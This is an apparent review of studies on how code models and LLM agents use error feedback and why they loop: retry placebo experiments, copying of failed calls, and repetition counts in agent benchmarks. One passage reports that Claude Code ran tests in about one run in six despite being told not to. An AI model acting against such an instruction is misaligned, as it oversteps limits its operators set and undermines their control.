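These experiments varied the explanation but always showed the model its failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of seeing that program from the effect of seeing the test output. Its design is based on placebo-controlled trials in medicine, which measure how much of an improvement comes from the treatment itself.

Verma used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code-writing models from Alibaba, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were the 378 short Python problems of MBPP+, an existing benchmark with extra tests added. Each model made one attempt with greedy decoding. For every task it failed, it then had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, under one of four conditions:

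- Under resampling, the model received the original prompt again and nothing else.
- Under the placebo, it received its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- Under feedback, it received the failed program together with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program had produced.
- Under reflection, it received the same feedback and an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

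The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end of the retries. The numbers in brackets are the tokens the model generated, in thousands.

| Condition | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Resampling | 74.9 (63) | 77.8 (76) | 82.0 (49) |
| Placebo | 68.8 (90) | 70.9 (89) | 80.2 (59) |
| Feedback | 68.8 (129) | 73.5 (84) | 81.0 (55) |
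| Reflection | 68.8 (345) | 74.3 (284) | 82.8 (122) |

Feedback appeared to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but lowered it by 6.1 points, or about 23 tasks, compared with resampling. The details of the test output made no measurable difference at any model size. Scores with feedback were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than with the placebo, all within the range of chance. Seeing the failed program lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6.1 and 6.9 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores were too close across conditions to tell apart.

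Resampling also used the fewest output tokens, partly because it succeeded sooner and needed fewer retries. Reflection used 2.5 times as many at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 times as many at 1.5 billion. The difference in total tokens is probably larger, because these counts leave out reflection's longer prompts, which include the failed program and the test output.

In the resampling condition, the harness still ran the tests after every attempt and stopped retrying when an attempt passed, so Verma's result is not evidence against testing code. It suggests that, for these models, nearly all the value of a test came from showing whether the code passed, which the harness can use without telling the model anything.

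### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. To measure it, he scored the textual similarity of each attempt to the previous one from 0 to 1. Showing the model its failed program raised the average score by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33 and 68 percent of these retries were near copies, scoring above 0.95, compared with 2 to 14 percent under resampling. A near copy of a wrong program is usually wrong too, so many of the eight retries were wasted.

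Reflection made the model slightly less anchored to its failed program, cutting near-identical retries by about a third compared with feedback alone. It also scored highest of the three conditions that showed the failed program, except at 1.5 billion parameters, where all three tied. Verma acknowledges that the similarity measure cannot explain the smaller differences. The placebo produced slightly less anchoring than feedback but did not score higher.

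To check whether longer prompts distract small models regardless of what the extra text contains, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. The models' scores did not change measurably, and he puts the largest plausible effect at 3.5 points either way. The check is useful but imperfect because it compares first attempts across all tasks, whereas the anchoring penalty arises in retries on tasks the model has already failed.

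Two other explanations, quantisation and a peculiarity of Qwen models, had less support. The main experiment used quantised models, whose parameters are rounded to save memory, and rounding might weaken a model's ability to use a long prompt. But with unrounded parameters, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 6.3 points lower with feedback than with resampling, almost the same loss as before. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from a different company. The placebo lowered its score by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion, and at both sizes feedback again did not reliably beat the placebo.

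### Why the penalty shrinks for better models

Across these six configurations, seeing the failed program hurt less as first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that the harm from anchoring depends on what is wrong with the failed program. If the program has the right structure and one wrong condition, a small edit can fix it, so keeping the rest of the text helps, but small edits won't reach a solution when the whole approach is wrong. Stronger models should produce more fixable failures.

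Part of the correlation is arithmetic, however. A model that solves more tasks on the first attempt has fewer to retry, so the penalty can affect fewer tasks. Dividing the loss by the share of tasks the model initially failed removes this effect.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Loss from placebo, in points | Loss as a share of initially failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
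| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, unrounded | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

The adjusted loss is about the same for the four weakest configurations and falls only for the two largest models. This still fits Verma's explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the correlation suggests. Extrapolating to frontier models would be unwise, though if the trend holds, they should lose little or nothing from seeing their failures.

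Short function-writing tasks may also understate how much feedback can help. In MBPP+, the prompt contains the whole specification and a complete rewrite takes only a few lines, so starting over loses almost nothing. In a large repository, an agent may have spent dozens of steps finding the relevant code, and starting over would discard that work. The fault may also depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as what another module returns or which library version is installed, and an error message can be the quickest way to learn them. Olausson and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own tasks, and add that real projects often have incomplete specifications and no test for each piece of code.

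### Evidence that the content can help

Test output looked more helpful in a second placebo experiment, although the models were even smaller. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three code-writing models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. He included only cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times, which gave 290 model-problem pairs. The models then wrote four new programs per case under each condition. A case counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the ordinary tests and a further set that had not appeared in any prompt.

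In one condition, the prompt showed the failed program and up to six of the tests it had failed, with their actual inputs and outputs. The matching placebo prompt showed the same program and the same number of bullet points, but the bullets listed generic requirements instead of failed tests. The totals below are calculated from the differences İşcan reports.

| Material added to the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
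|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Here, real test results more than doubled the number of solved cases compared with the placebo, so the content of the feedback did matter. But they only offset the harm done by showing the failed program, and the result was no better than resampling. The advantage over the placebo is also unreliable, since it reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases. In later experiments, two richer kinds of content, a nearly correct program and a trace of its execution, did no better than their placebos.

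İşcan and Verma disagree about whether test output helps more than a placebo, possibly because their experiments differed. İşcan's cases were harder, and his prompts showed up to six failed tests, whereas Verma's showed one failing input. Several examples may reveal a pattern that one does not, but this is a guess because neither experiment varied the number of examples.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites İşcan's study as evidence about why feedback helps, but its summary does not mention the tie with resampling. The survey pairs the study with a larger experiment, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), which used models with up to 120 billion parameters.

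In that experiment, one model, the student, attempts a problem. If a program finds the answer wrong, another model, the teacher, writes feedback without giving the answer away, and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in total. Thirteen open models took both roles. For comparison, each student also revised its work without feedback and with its own feedback. The table shows the average gain in percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth.

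| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (contest programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Students with no feedback achieved about half the improvement of students with the best teacher. The other half is substantial, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the scores, which favours lucky pairings. The students without feedback also still saw their previous attempt, so they may have anchored on it. The experiment has no resampling condition, so it cannot show whether good feedback works better than a fresh attempt.

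The programming results are the most relevant to agents, because there the teacher also saw the test results, including details of the first failure. A student acting as its own teacher therefore saw them too, while a student revising without feedback did not. Strong models benefited from the test results, with Qwen3.5-27B ending at 81.4 percent instead of 71.9 and Google's Gemma 4 31B at 91.4 instead of 84.2. Meta's small Llama models did worse, with the 3-billion-parameter version falling from 13.7 to 8.4 percent and the 8-billion-parameter version from 14.5 to 12.5.

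With Qwen3.5-4B as its teacher, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 45.9 percent, so it could evidently use explanations of failed tests that it could not have written itself. Some of this gain may come from teachers revealing part of the solution, although a check on the mathematics and language tasks found such leaks in no more than 5 percent of teacher messages. Overall, the gains depended mostly on which model was the student, which explained more than three quarters of the variation, while the choice of teacher explained at most about an eighth.

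### Coding agents with and without test runs

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, studied the question in real repositories with commercial agents. They first examined 7,745 published runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and found that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. They then gave three agents 200 of the bugs, 100 from each of two versions of the benchmark. Each agent worked on the bugs once with no limits on running code and once in a restricted setup, where it was told not to run the project's tests or scripts and the software the project needs was not installed.

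| Agent and model | Benchmark | Fixed without execution | Fixed with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 14% |

Letting the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, execute code raised their scores by an average of 1.25 points, which is within the range of chance. Forbidding execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56 to 62 percent and its running time by about half. The reductions were much smaller for Codex, because it used many tokens either way.

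The experiment is too small to show that execution makes no difference. With 100 bugs in each comparison, only one of the six results was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 points. Claude Code also tried to run tests despite the rule in about one run in six, and some of these attempts gave it usable results. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on the Verified bugs, Claude Code fixed 63 percent, 4 points fewer than with full access. These figures are compatible with execution helping Claude Code by a few points.

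The bugs come from public projects, so the models may also have seen some of the fixes in training, and would then have little need for tests. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution and found that 24 percent of Claude Code's and 1 percent of Codex's were identical. Word-for-word recall therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but a model could still remember the idea of a fix and write it differently each time.

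Test output had few chances to help in these runs. The commercial agents completed 54 to 66 percent of their cases in a single edit, so they had no failed attempt to correct. In the cases that Lin and colleagues analysed, the agents found a correct file to edit more than 95 percent of the time even without running anything. In 81 to 100 percent of the failed cases, the patch passed the tests that the agent chose to run but not the official ones, so the agent saw passing results instead of an error message it could learn from.

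OpenCode's problem was instead that long test logs crowded out other material, because its model could handle only 65,000 tokens at a time. With unrestricted execution, it submitted a patch for barely half the bugs. It did best, fixing 14 and 17 percent, when the prompt set a budget of one test run. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a single well-chosen run is enough for a small model. But the agent ignored the budget and started more than ten test runs per bug, so the prompt must have helped for some reason other than reducing the number of tests.

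All three could still learn a great deal about the code by searching the repository and reading files, so these results don't show that agents can work without environment feedback. The experiment measures what running tests adds for an agent that can already search and read. The gain appears to be a few points at most on bugs where a capable model's first patch is usually right, or wrong in a way its own tests miss.

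### What a useful message contains

A bare failure notice gives the model the least information, only that its last program was wrong. The harness has already used that result to decide whether to continue. In Verma's and İşcan's experiments, showing the model such a notice with the failed program led to worse results than showing no message at all.

An expected value gives a model more information, because it can show what the program should do when the task description is unclear. Cupiał and colleagues found that giving teachers a reference solution barely improved results in programming, where they already had test results. On the language puzzles, where teachers had no test results, giving Gemma 4 teachers the correct answer raised their students' final score from 19.5 to 46.3 percent. A teacher needs some outside evidence of what is correct, and a failed test with its expected value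 may be enough. The evidence is mixed on whether such a test helps small models working without a teacher. It helped in İşcan's main sample and had no measurable effect in Verma's.

Telling a model where a fault is helps when the model cannot find it by itself. In the puzzle experiments by Tyen and colleagues, restarting from the true position of a mistake corrected about twice as many answers, or more, as restarting from a random position. Test output often gives only the line where a program crashed, which may be far from the mistake. FLARE, a system described by Chen, Wang and Qu, tries to address this with a small model that predicts which lines are at fault. Commercial agents on SWE-bench seldom had difficulty finding the right file, so a message naming it would have helped them little.

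The evidence is strongest for giving the model an accurate explanation of what caused the failure. Human explanations raised GPT-4's repair rate from 33.3 to 52.6 percent, and students with good teachers gained roughly twice as much as students who had no feedback. A test run rarely identifies the cause directly, so the model has to infer it from the other details, and a weak model often gets it wrong.

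The `mean` function from the first section shows how these kinds of feedback differ. "The tests failed" gives the model no reason to abandon its `is None` check. A `ZeroDivisionError` with a line number points to the division, where the program crashed, but the mistake is in the check. "`mean([])` should return 0" states the required behaviour, which the programmer's request had already made clear. "An empty list is not `None`, so the early return never runs" identifies the faulty assumption, and the correct edit follows almost directly from that.

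## Why do agents repeat an action they have just seen fail?

When an agent repeats a failed action despite an error message, the cause may be the transcript itself. The harness records a failure by copying the failed action into the transcript along with the error, and language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context. People usually assume instead that the model did not understand the message. A clearer message should help if they are right, but if the copied text is the cause, the harness has to change what it puts in the transcript.

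Gumaan designed an experiment that separates the two effects and ran it on six models small enough for a laptop.

### Corrective gain

Suppose the model has the text *C* in front of it and attempts an action *a*, which fails with the error message *o*. The harness appends both. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of this record as

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*))

*G* is the log-probability of the failed action before the harness records the failure, minus its log-probability afterwards. It is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the failed action again, and negative if the record makes that more likely.

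The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, measured in nats (natural-log units). Adding 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and adding 10 nats multiplies it by about 22,000. To measure it, the software feeds the model the action one token at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each token. The model generates nothing, so sampling adds no noise.

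*G* combines the effect of having the action in the transcript with the effect of learning that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan scored the same action after a third text, in which a neutral observation *n* follows the action. It acknowledges the call ("Call recorded.") but reports neither success nor failure. This gives two terms:

copying term = log π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *n*)) − log π(*a* | *C*)

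meaning term = log π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *o*)) − log π(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *n*))

Adding the two terms cancels the quantity containing *n* and leaves −*G*. The copying term measures the effect of the action's presence alone, and the meaning term measures the effect of replacing the neutral message with the error message. The meaning term would be close to zero in a model that ignored error messages, but negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term in a model that learned from them as intended.

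### One item in numbers

Gumaan's main test environment is a simulated office with twelve tools. In one kind of item, the correct call is `list_events(date='2026-09-19')`, and the failed call has the date in everyday form, `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`. Because the paper reports averages rather than scores for individual items, the table starts from invented log-probabilities of −20 for the failed call and −8 for the correct one, and applies the average changes for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

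| Text before the model | Failed call | Correct call |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20 (1 in 485 million) | −8 (1 in 3,000) |
| Failed call and neutral observation | −10.09 (1 in 24,000) | – |
| Failed call and error message | −6.09 (1 in 440) | −9.25 (1 in 10,400) |

The corrective gain is −20 − (−6.09) = −13.91. Copying contributes 9.91 nats, which makes the failed call about 20,000 times as probable. The error message adds 4.00 nats, a factor of 55, when it should have made the call less probable. Before the attempt, the correct call was about 160,000 times as probable as the wrong one, but afterwards the wrong call is about 24 times as probable as the correct one.

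The failed call still has a probability of only 1 in 440, because the model could write many other things. A huge relative increase therefore doesn't mean that an agent will repeat the call, so Gumaan also reports two measures closer to behaviour. One is the probability of the failed call when the model can choose only between it, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The other is the share of items on which greedy decoding reproduces the failed call exactly.

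### Results for six small models

The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Gains are in nats, and the repeat probability is the one over four candidates.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying | Meaning | Repeat probability | Exact greedy repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
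| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3 and Llama the two terms do not quite sum to the total, presumably because the averages cover slightly different items.)

The average probability of repeating the failed action rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The gain was negative for every model and on at least 90 percent of items. It averaged −17.38 nats per action, or −1.03 nats per token. The latter multiplies each token's odds by 2.8. The copied string accounted for 83 percent of the effect.

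Exact repeats of the failed call under greedy decoding rose from 0 to 19 percent on average, but nearly all came from the three SmolLM2 models. Two of the other models never repeated the call, even though it had become far more probable.

The meaning of an error message has only a small effect, and it makes the model more likely to repeat the failed call, not less. Gumaan suggests that this is because the message names the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more text to copy. Whether the message reported success or failure also made little difference. For five of the six models, replacing a success message with a failure message changed the log-probability of repeating the call by less than 1 nat.

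Gumaan also found the pattern in program repair, tested on three of the models. The failed actions were short Python programs, each with one deliberate fault, and the error messages came from the real Python interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. The meaning term was slightly negative here, so the interpreter's messages pushed the models away from the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

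### Changing the record

If copying causes most of the effect, rewording the error message should make little difference, and removing the failed call should make a large one. Gumaan tested this by rewriting the record of the same failures. Cutting the error message to just a category name lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 0.28 nats, and expanding it to name the correct argument lowered it by 0.20, but neither drop is distinguishable from zero. An instruction not to repeat failed calls also made no measurable difference (+0.07 nats).

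Agents were more likely to repeat a failed call when the transcript contained extra copies of it. An error message that quoted the call, as Python's error output often does, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely than with the standard record. Showing the same call failing twice increased the likelihood by 3.33 nats, and showing it failing three times increased it by 4.03.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. The harness can generate this description from its own error data, for example "attempt 1 failed: find_contact, an argument name was not recognised". The exact wording mattered little, since a bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well.

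As a control, Gumaan recorded the failure of a different wrong call. This made the scored call 13.71 nats less likely than it was under the standard record, so the effect depends mostly on the particular string, not on the presence of a failure. The true difference may be larger because the two calls shared most of their tokens.

### Remedies in complete runs

These measurements stop a run at a single decision. The complete runs described in the first section, which used Qwen2.5-0.5B with greedy decoding, show what happens when an agent makes its own mistakes. The agent had at most six actions per task, and the harness handled failures in one of six ways. A run "ended in a loop" if it used all six actions and repeated one of them.

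| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved, of 24 | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with a "do not repeat" instruction | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Described the failure without quoting the call | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the record but banned the failed string | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and banned the string | 8 | 7% | 4% |
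| Deleted the failed attempt | 8 | 80% | 67% |

The decoder, the software that picks each token, enforces the ban on failed calls. When the model has written all of a failed call except its last token, the decoder sets the probability of that token to zero. Banning the first token would also block the correct call, which usually begins the same way. The few remaining repeats were malformed strings, such as calls with an unclosed bracket, which the ban did not catch.

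The ban cut exact repeats from 31 to 8 percent, a clear difference even in this small sample, but the agent solved no more tasks. In one run that shows why, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. Without the ban, it did the conversion, then submitted the same faulty `write_file` call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan chose this task because it had the most repeats, so it is an extreme case.

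Describing the failure seemed to halve the number of repeated actions, but with 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The agent also solved two fewer tasks this way, perhaps because the model sometimes needs its earlier output in context to correct it.

The instruction, by contrast, had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10 and used fewer tokens. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, though the instruction may have made the model more careful in general. The agent also wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call in 18 percent of its actions. This fault was more common than repetition, and changing the record of failures would not fix it.

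### Why deletion made repetition worse

Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 because it restores the text *C* that produced the failure. As the first section explained, a greedy agent given the same text makes the same call, so it stays stuck until the run ends. If its first action succeeds, its second fails and it repeats that call through the sixth, four of its five failed actions, or 80 percent, are repeats. The measured rate is therefore about as high as it could be.

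This result also limits what we can conclude from the negative corrective gains. With the failure left in the transcript, only 31 percent of failed actions were repeats, so keeping the failure broke far more loops than deleting it. The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of mistakes. The scored items used constructed mistakes that no model would have made under greedy decoding, so their probability could rise a lot. In the complete runs, each failed action was already the model's first choice, so recording it could hardly raise its rank and often led the model to choose a different action.

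Sampling would change the comparison. Suppose the model gives the failed action a probability of 0.7 when it sees *C*. If the harness deletes each failure and samples at temperature 1, the chance that all five retries repeat the action is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If keeping the record raised the probability to 0.9, that chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Deletion would then produce more varied attempts, though not necessarily better ones. Gumaan did not test the agent with sampling, but the anchoring that Verma measured in code repair at temperature 0.8 supports the calculation.

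Gumaan concludes that the text after a failure must differ from the text before it, and that the difference must not be the failed action itself. For a greedy agent, neither deleting the failed attempt nor keeping the ordinary transcript satisfies this rule, because deletion restores the earlier text and the transcript adds the failed action.

### How copying works

Gumaan links the copying term to two findings from 2022, though he did not examine the models' internals. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, model components that find an earlier occurrence of the text just written and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In the calendar example, when the model writes `list_events(date='`, the transcript already contains the same characters followed by `September`. An induction head would raise the probability of `September` even though an error message follows the earlier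 call.

Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence appears in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again. Gumaan's results for two and three failures fit this pattern, even though an error message followed every copy. An agent that has already repeated a failed call is therefore more likely to make it again than one that has failed once. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents' reasoning under misleading conditions, starts agents after three or six repetitions of the same action. Some of them then changed their action without mentioning the repetition in their reasoning, so leaving a loop does not prove that a model has recognised it.

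### Temperature and loops

If loops come from a model repeatedly taking its most probable option, they should be more common at low temperatures. Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, found this pattern in agents built on diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, beginning with those they are most confident about. Qiu and colleagues argue that filling blanks this way makes repetition especially likely, because the model can confidently copy a failed action from the transcript before it has settled what to do next.

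They tested two such models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, each with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks, science tasks, a grid world and text adventures. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models retried more at the lower of two temperatures. The two temperatures were only 0.1 apart, and all of them lay between 0.8 and 1.0, so the comparisons don't cover temperatures near zero. As in Gumaan's runs, fewer retries did not always bring more success. In one setting, a method of choosing actions reduced repetition but lowered the success rate.

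Models can also get stuck repeating themselves within their written reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that open reasoning models given competition mathematics problems often repeat the same passage endlessly at low temperatures. Within a model family, smaller models looped more, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers under greedy decoding. These models received no error messages between repetitions, so the result shows only that low temperature and small size encourage loops in general.

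### False observations that helped

Variation can also come from the environment. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave GPT-4o a simulated mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which lock others in place. The model had up to 20 moves to discover, by trial, the right order to move them in. The software reported the opposite of what a move had done with a probability that ranged from 0 to 60 percent.

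GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials when the reports were accurate. When 40 percent of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, and loops were about 26 percent less common. Zenkri and Brock defined loops as sequences of three or more moves that recur within a trial. When more than 40 percent of the reports were false, success fell and loops increased again.

A false report changes the transcript, which may be enough to stop the model from repeating a sequence. But the link between loops and success is only a correlation, and each noise level had just 30 trials. With four parts and 20 moves, more varied guessing might also be a good strategy in itself. Zenkri and Brock say that the gain need not reflect better reasoning.

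### Does the effect persist in larger models?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of corrective gain for a model larger than those Gumaan tested. Within each family he tested, the effect was milder in the larger model because it copied less, not because it used the error message better. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan rejects this figure because leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and all these values are far above the size of the largest model he tested.

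Other experiments, which measure different things, show that past errors do affect much larger models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

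Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. It occurred even in Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters and were almost perfect when the history was correct. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but telling it to check its earlier answers did not reliably help. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

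Self-conditioning means making new errors, not repeating the same one as an agent in a loop does. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this repetition in *Pigeonholing*. They put a wrong answer into a conversation as the model's own, sometimes several times, and then asked the same question again. Five earlier wrong programs lowered the coding accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 36 percent. Earlier wrong answers lowered accuracy on geometry problems by 37 percent.

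Nam and colleagues checked whether wrong answers from seven smaller models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, were copies of a planted mistake. On four-option science questions, a wrong answer picked at random would match the planted mistake a third of the time. After the mistake was repeated five times, between 65 and 94 percent of the models' wrong answers matched it. Large models also copied correct material. After seeing the same valid program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 50 identical answers to three of five programming problems that have several solutions.

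Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost accuracy on the geometry problems, even though it reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not always prevent a model's earlier mistakes from leading to new ones. Sinha and colleagues may have found a different result because they requested a new sum in each turn, while Nam and colleagues repeated a question whose supposed answer was already in the text. Neither group told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, so their experiments provide evidence about copying but not about whether an error message can overcome it.

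Qiu and colleagues did make one comparison at points where an action had just failed. At these 208 points, LLaDA scored the failed action higher than a sensible alternative, while a conventional Qwen model scored the alternative higher. However, the comparison favours Qwen, because a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had picked the alternatives. *DeLoop* (2026), a method for training agents out of repetition, reports that loops persist even without a verbatim transcript, when the harness replaces a long history with a summary designed to preserve past actions.

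The case for copying as the main cause rests on one preprint. Gumaan constructed its mistakes and simulated office, and its complete runs cover only one model, with half a billion parameters. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, Gumaan writes that describing failures raised task success, but the results table shows a fall from 42 to 33 percent. In larger models, copying might continue to weaken, or the error message might begin to outweigh it. Gumaan estimates that a few hundred scoring passes per model would be enough to find out.

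## How do coding and terminal agents get stuck?

Gumaan's small agent got stuck by resubmitting a call that had just failed. Copying from the transcript may explain this kind of repetition. But agents that fix bugs or work at a command line can also spend dozens of steps on actions that all differ without getting closer to finishing the task.

### Four forms of loop

Agents get stuck in at least four ways. The second and third traces below are invented.

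1. The agent repeats one call. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the example of an agent that typed `HEAD NORTH` into a terminal session three times in a row.
2. Two calls alternate. An agent looking for a port number opens `config.py`, which refers to `settings.py`. It opens `settings.py`, which refers back to `config.py`, and then it opens `config.py` again.
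3. The agent fixes one thing, breaks another and reverts. It changes a date format so that the invoice test passes, but now the export test fails. It restores the old format, the invoice test fails again, and it returns to its first change.
4. The agent varies its actions but keeps the same wrong diagnosis. Each command or edit is new, and each rests on the same false belief about the cause.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of the fourth kind. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and set its access rules. It first ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed with the error `sudo: not found`, which meant that `sudo` was not installed. The agent misread this as a lack of permission.

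The agent's second command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which again returned `sudo: not found`. In a Unix shell, the part after `&&` runs only if the part before it succeeds, so the error showed that the agent had created the directory it believed it could not create. It still moved on to `/tmp/srv/shared` and then to a folder in its home directory, where it set up and checked the access rules. The home directory was `/root`, which normally belongs to the administrator, so the agent probably never needed `sudo`.

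Software can find the first two forms by comparing each call with recent ones, although a rule that looks only for identical calls in a row will miss alternation. Fix–break–revert is harder to detect because the agent may write the reversal as a new edit, so the harness would have to compare file contents. An observer has to understand the error message to recognise the wrong diagnosis in the `sudo` case.

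Identical calls are also common in healthy runs. A programmer who runs the same test after every edit isn't in a loop, because the code has changed in between.

### How often agents repeat themselves

The best-defined count of exact repetition comes from a testing exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The UK AI Security Institute led the cybersecurity part. Two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, attempted "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program or file. The tasks included 40 professional-level ones from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In the standard setup, each model had ten attempts per task at temperature 0.7, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

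Seah and colleagues counted an attempt as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments in at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4 percent of Model F's attempts and 28.9 percent of Model E's. The count covers only the standard setup, and the report does not state whether it includes both benchmarks.

A second measure flagged an attempt when the written reasoning in two consecutive turns shared more than 75 percent of its vocabulary. It flagged 3.6 percent of Model F's attempts and 55.3 percent of Model E's. In one flagged attempt, Model E called the `give_up` tool because the system had not responded to its earlier tool calls. That call got no response either, so in the next turn Model E wrote again, in the same words, that it was giving up.

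Model E looped more than twice as often as Model F but was a slightly better agent. In a comparison of prompts, it solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks with the standard prompt, while Model F solved 56.5 percent. Model F avoided some loops by quitting, which it did in about 40 percent of its failed attempts. Model E seldom quit, and on Cybench it used up its token allowance in about 81 percent of its failures. Doubling the allowance to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate.

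When Model E's temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool calls it made on Intercode rose by about 142 percent, while its average score fell by about 39 percent. A higher temperature may break up exact repetition, but at these settings it also seems to have produced more bad ideas.

Some agents had little chance of getting unstuck because of faults in the task environment. One Intercode task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Another task referred to a file as `encrypt.txt` when it was called `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. Most of the affected tasks still had another solution, but an agent that kept retrying an approach the fault had blocked would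 not find it.

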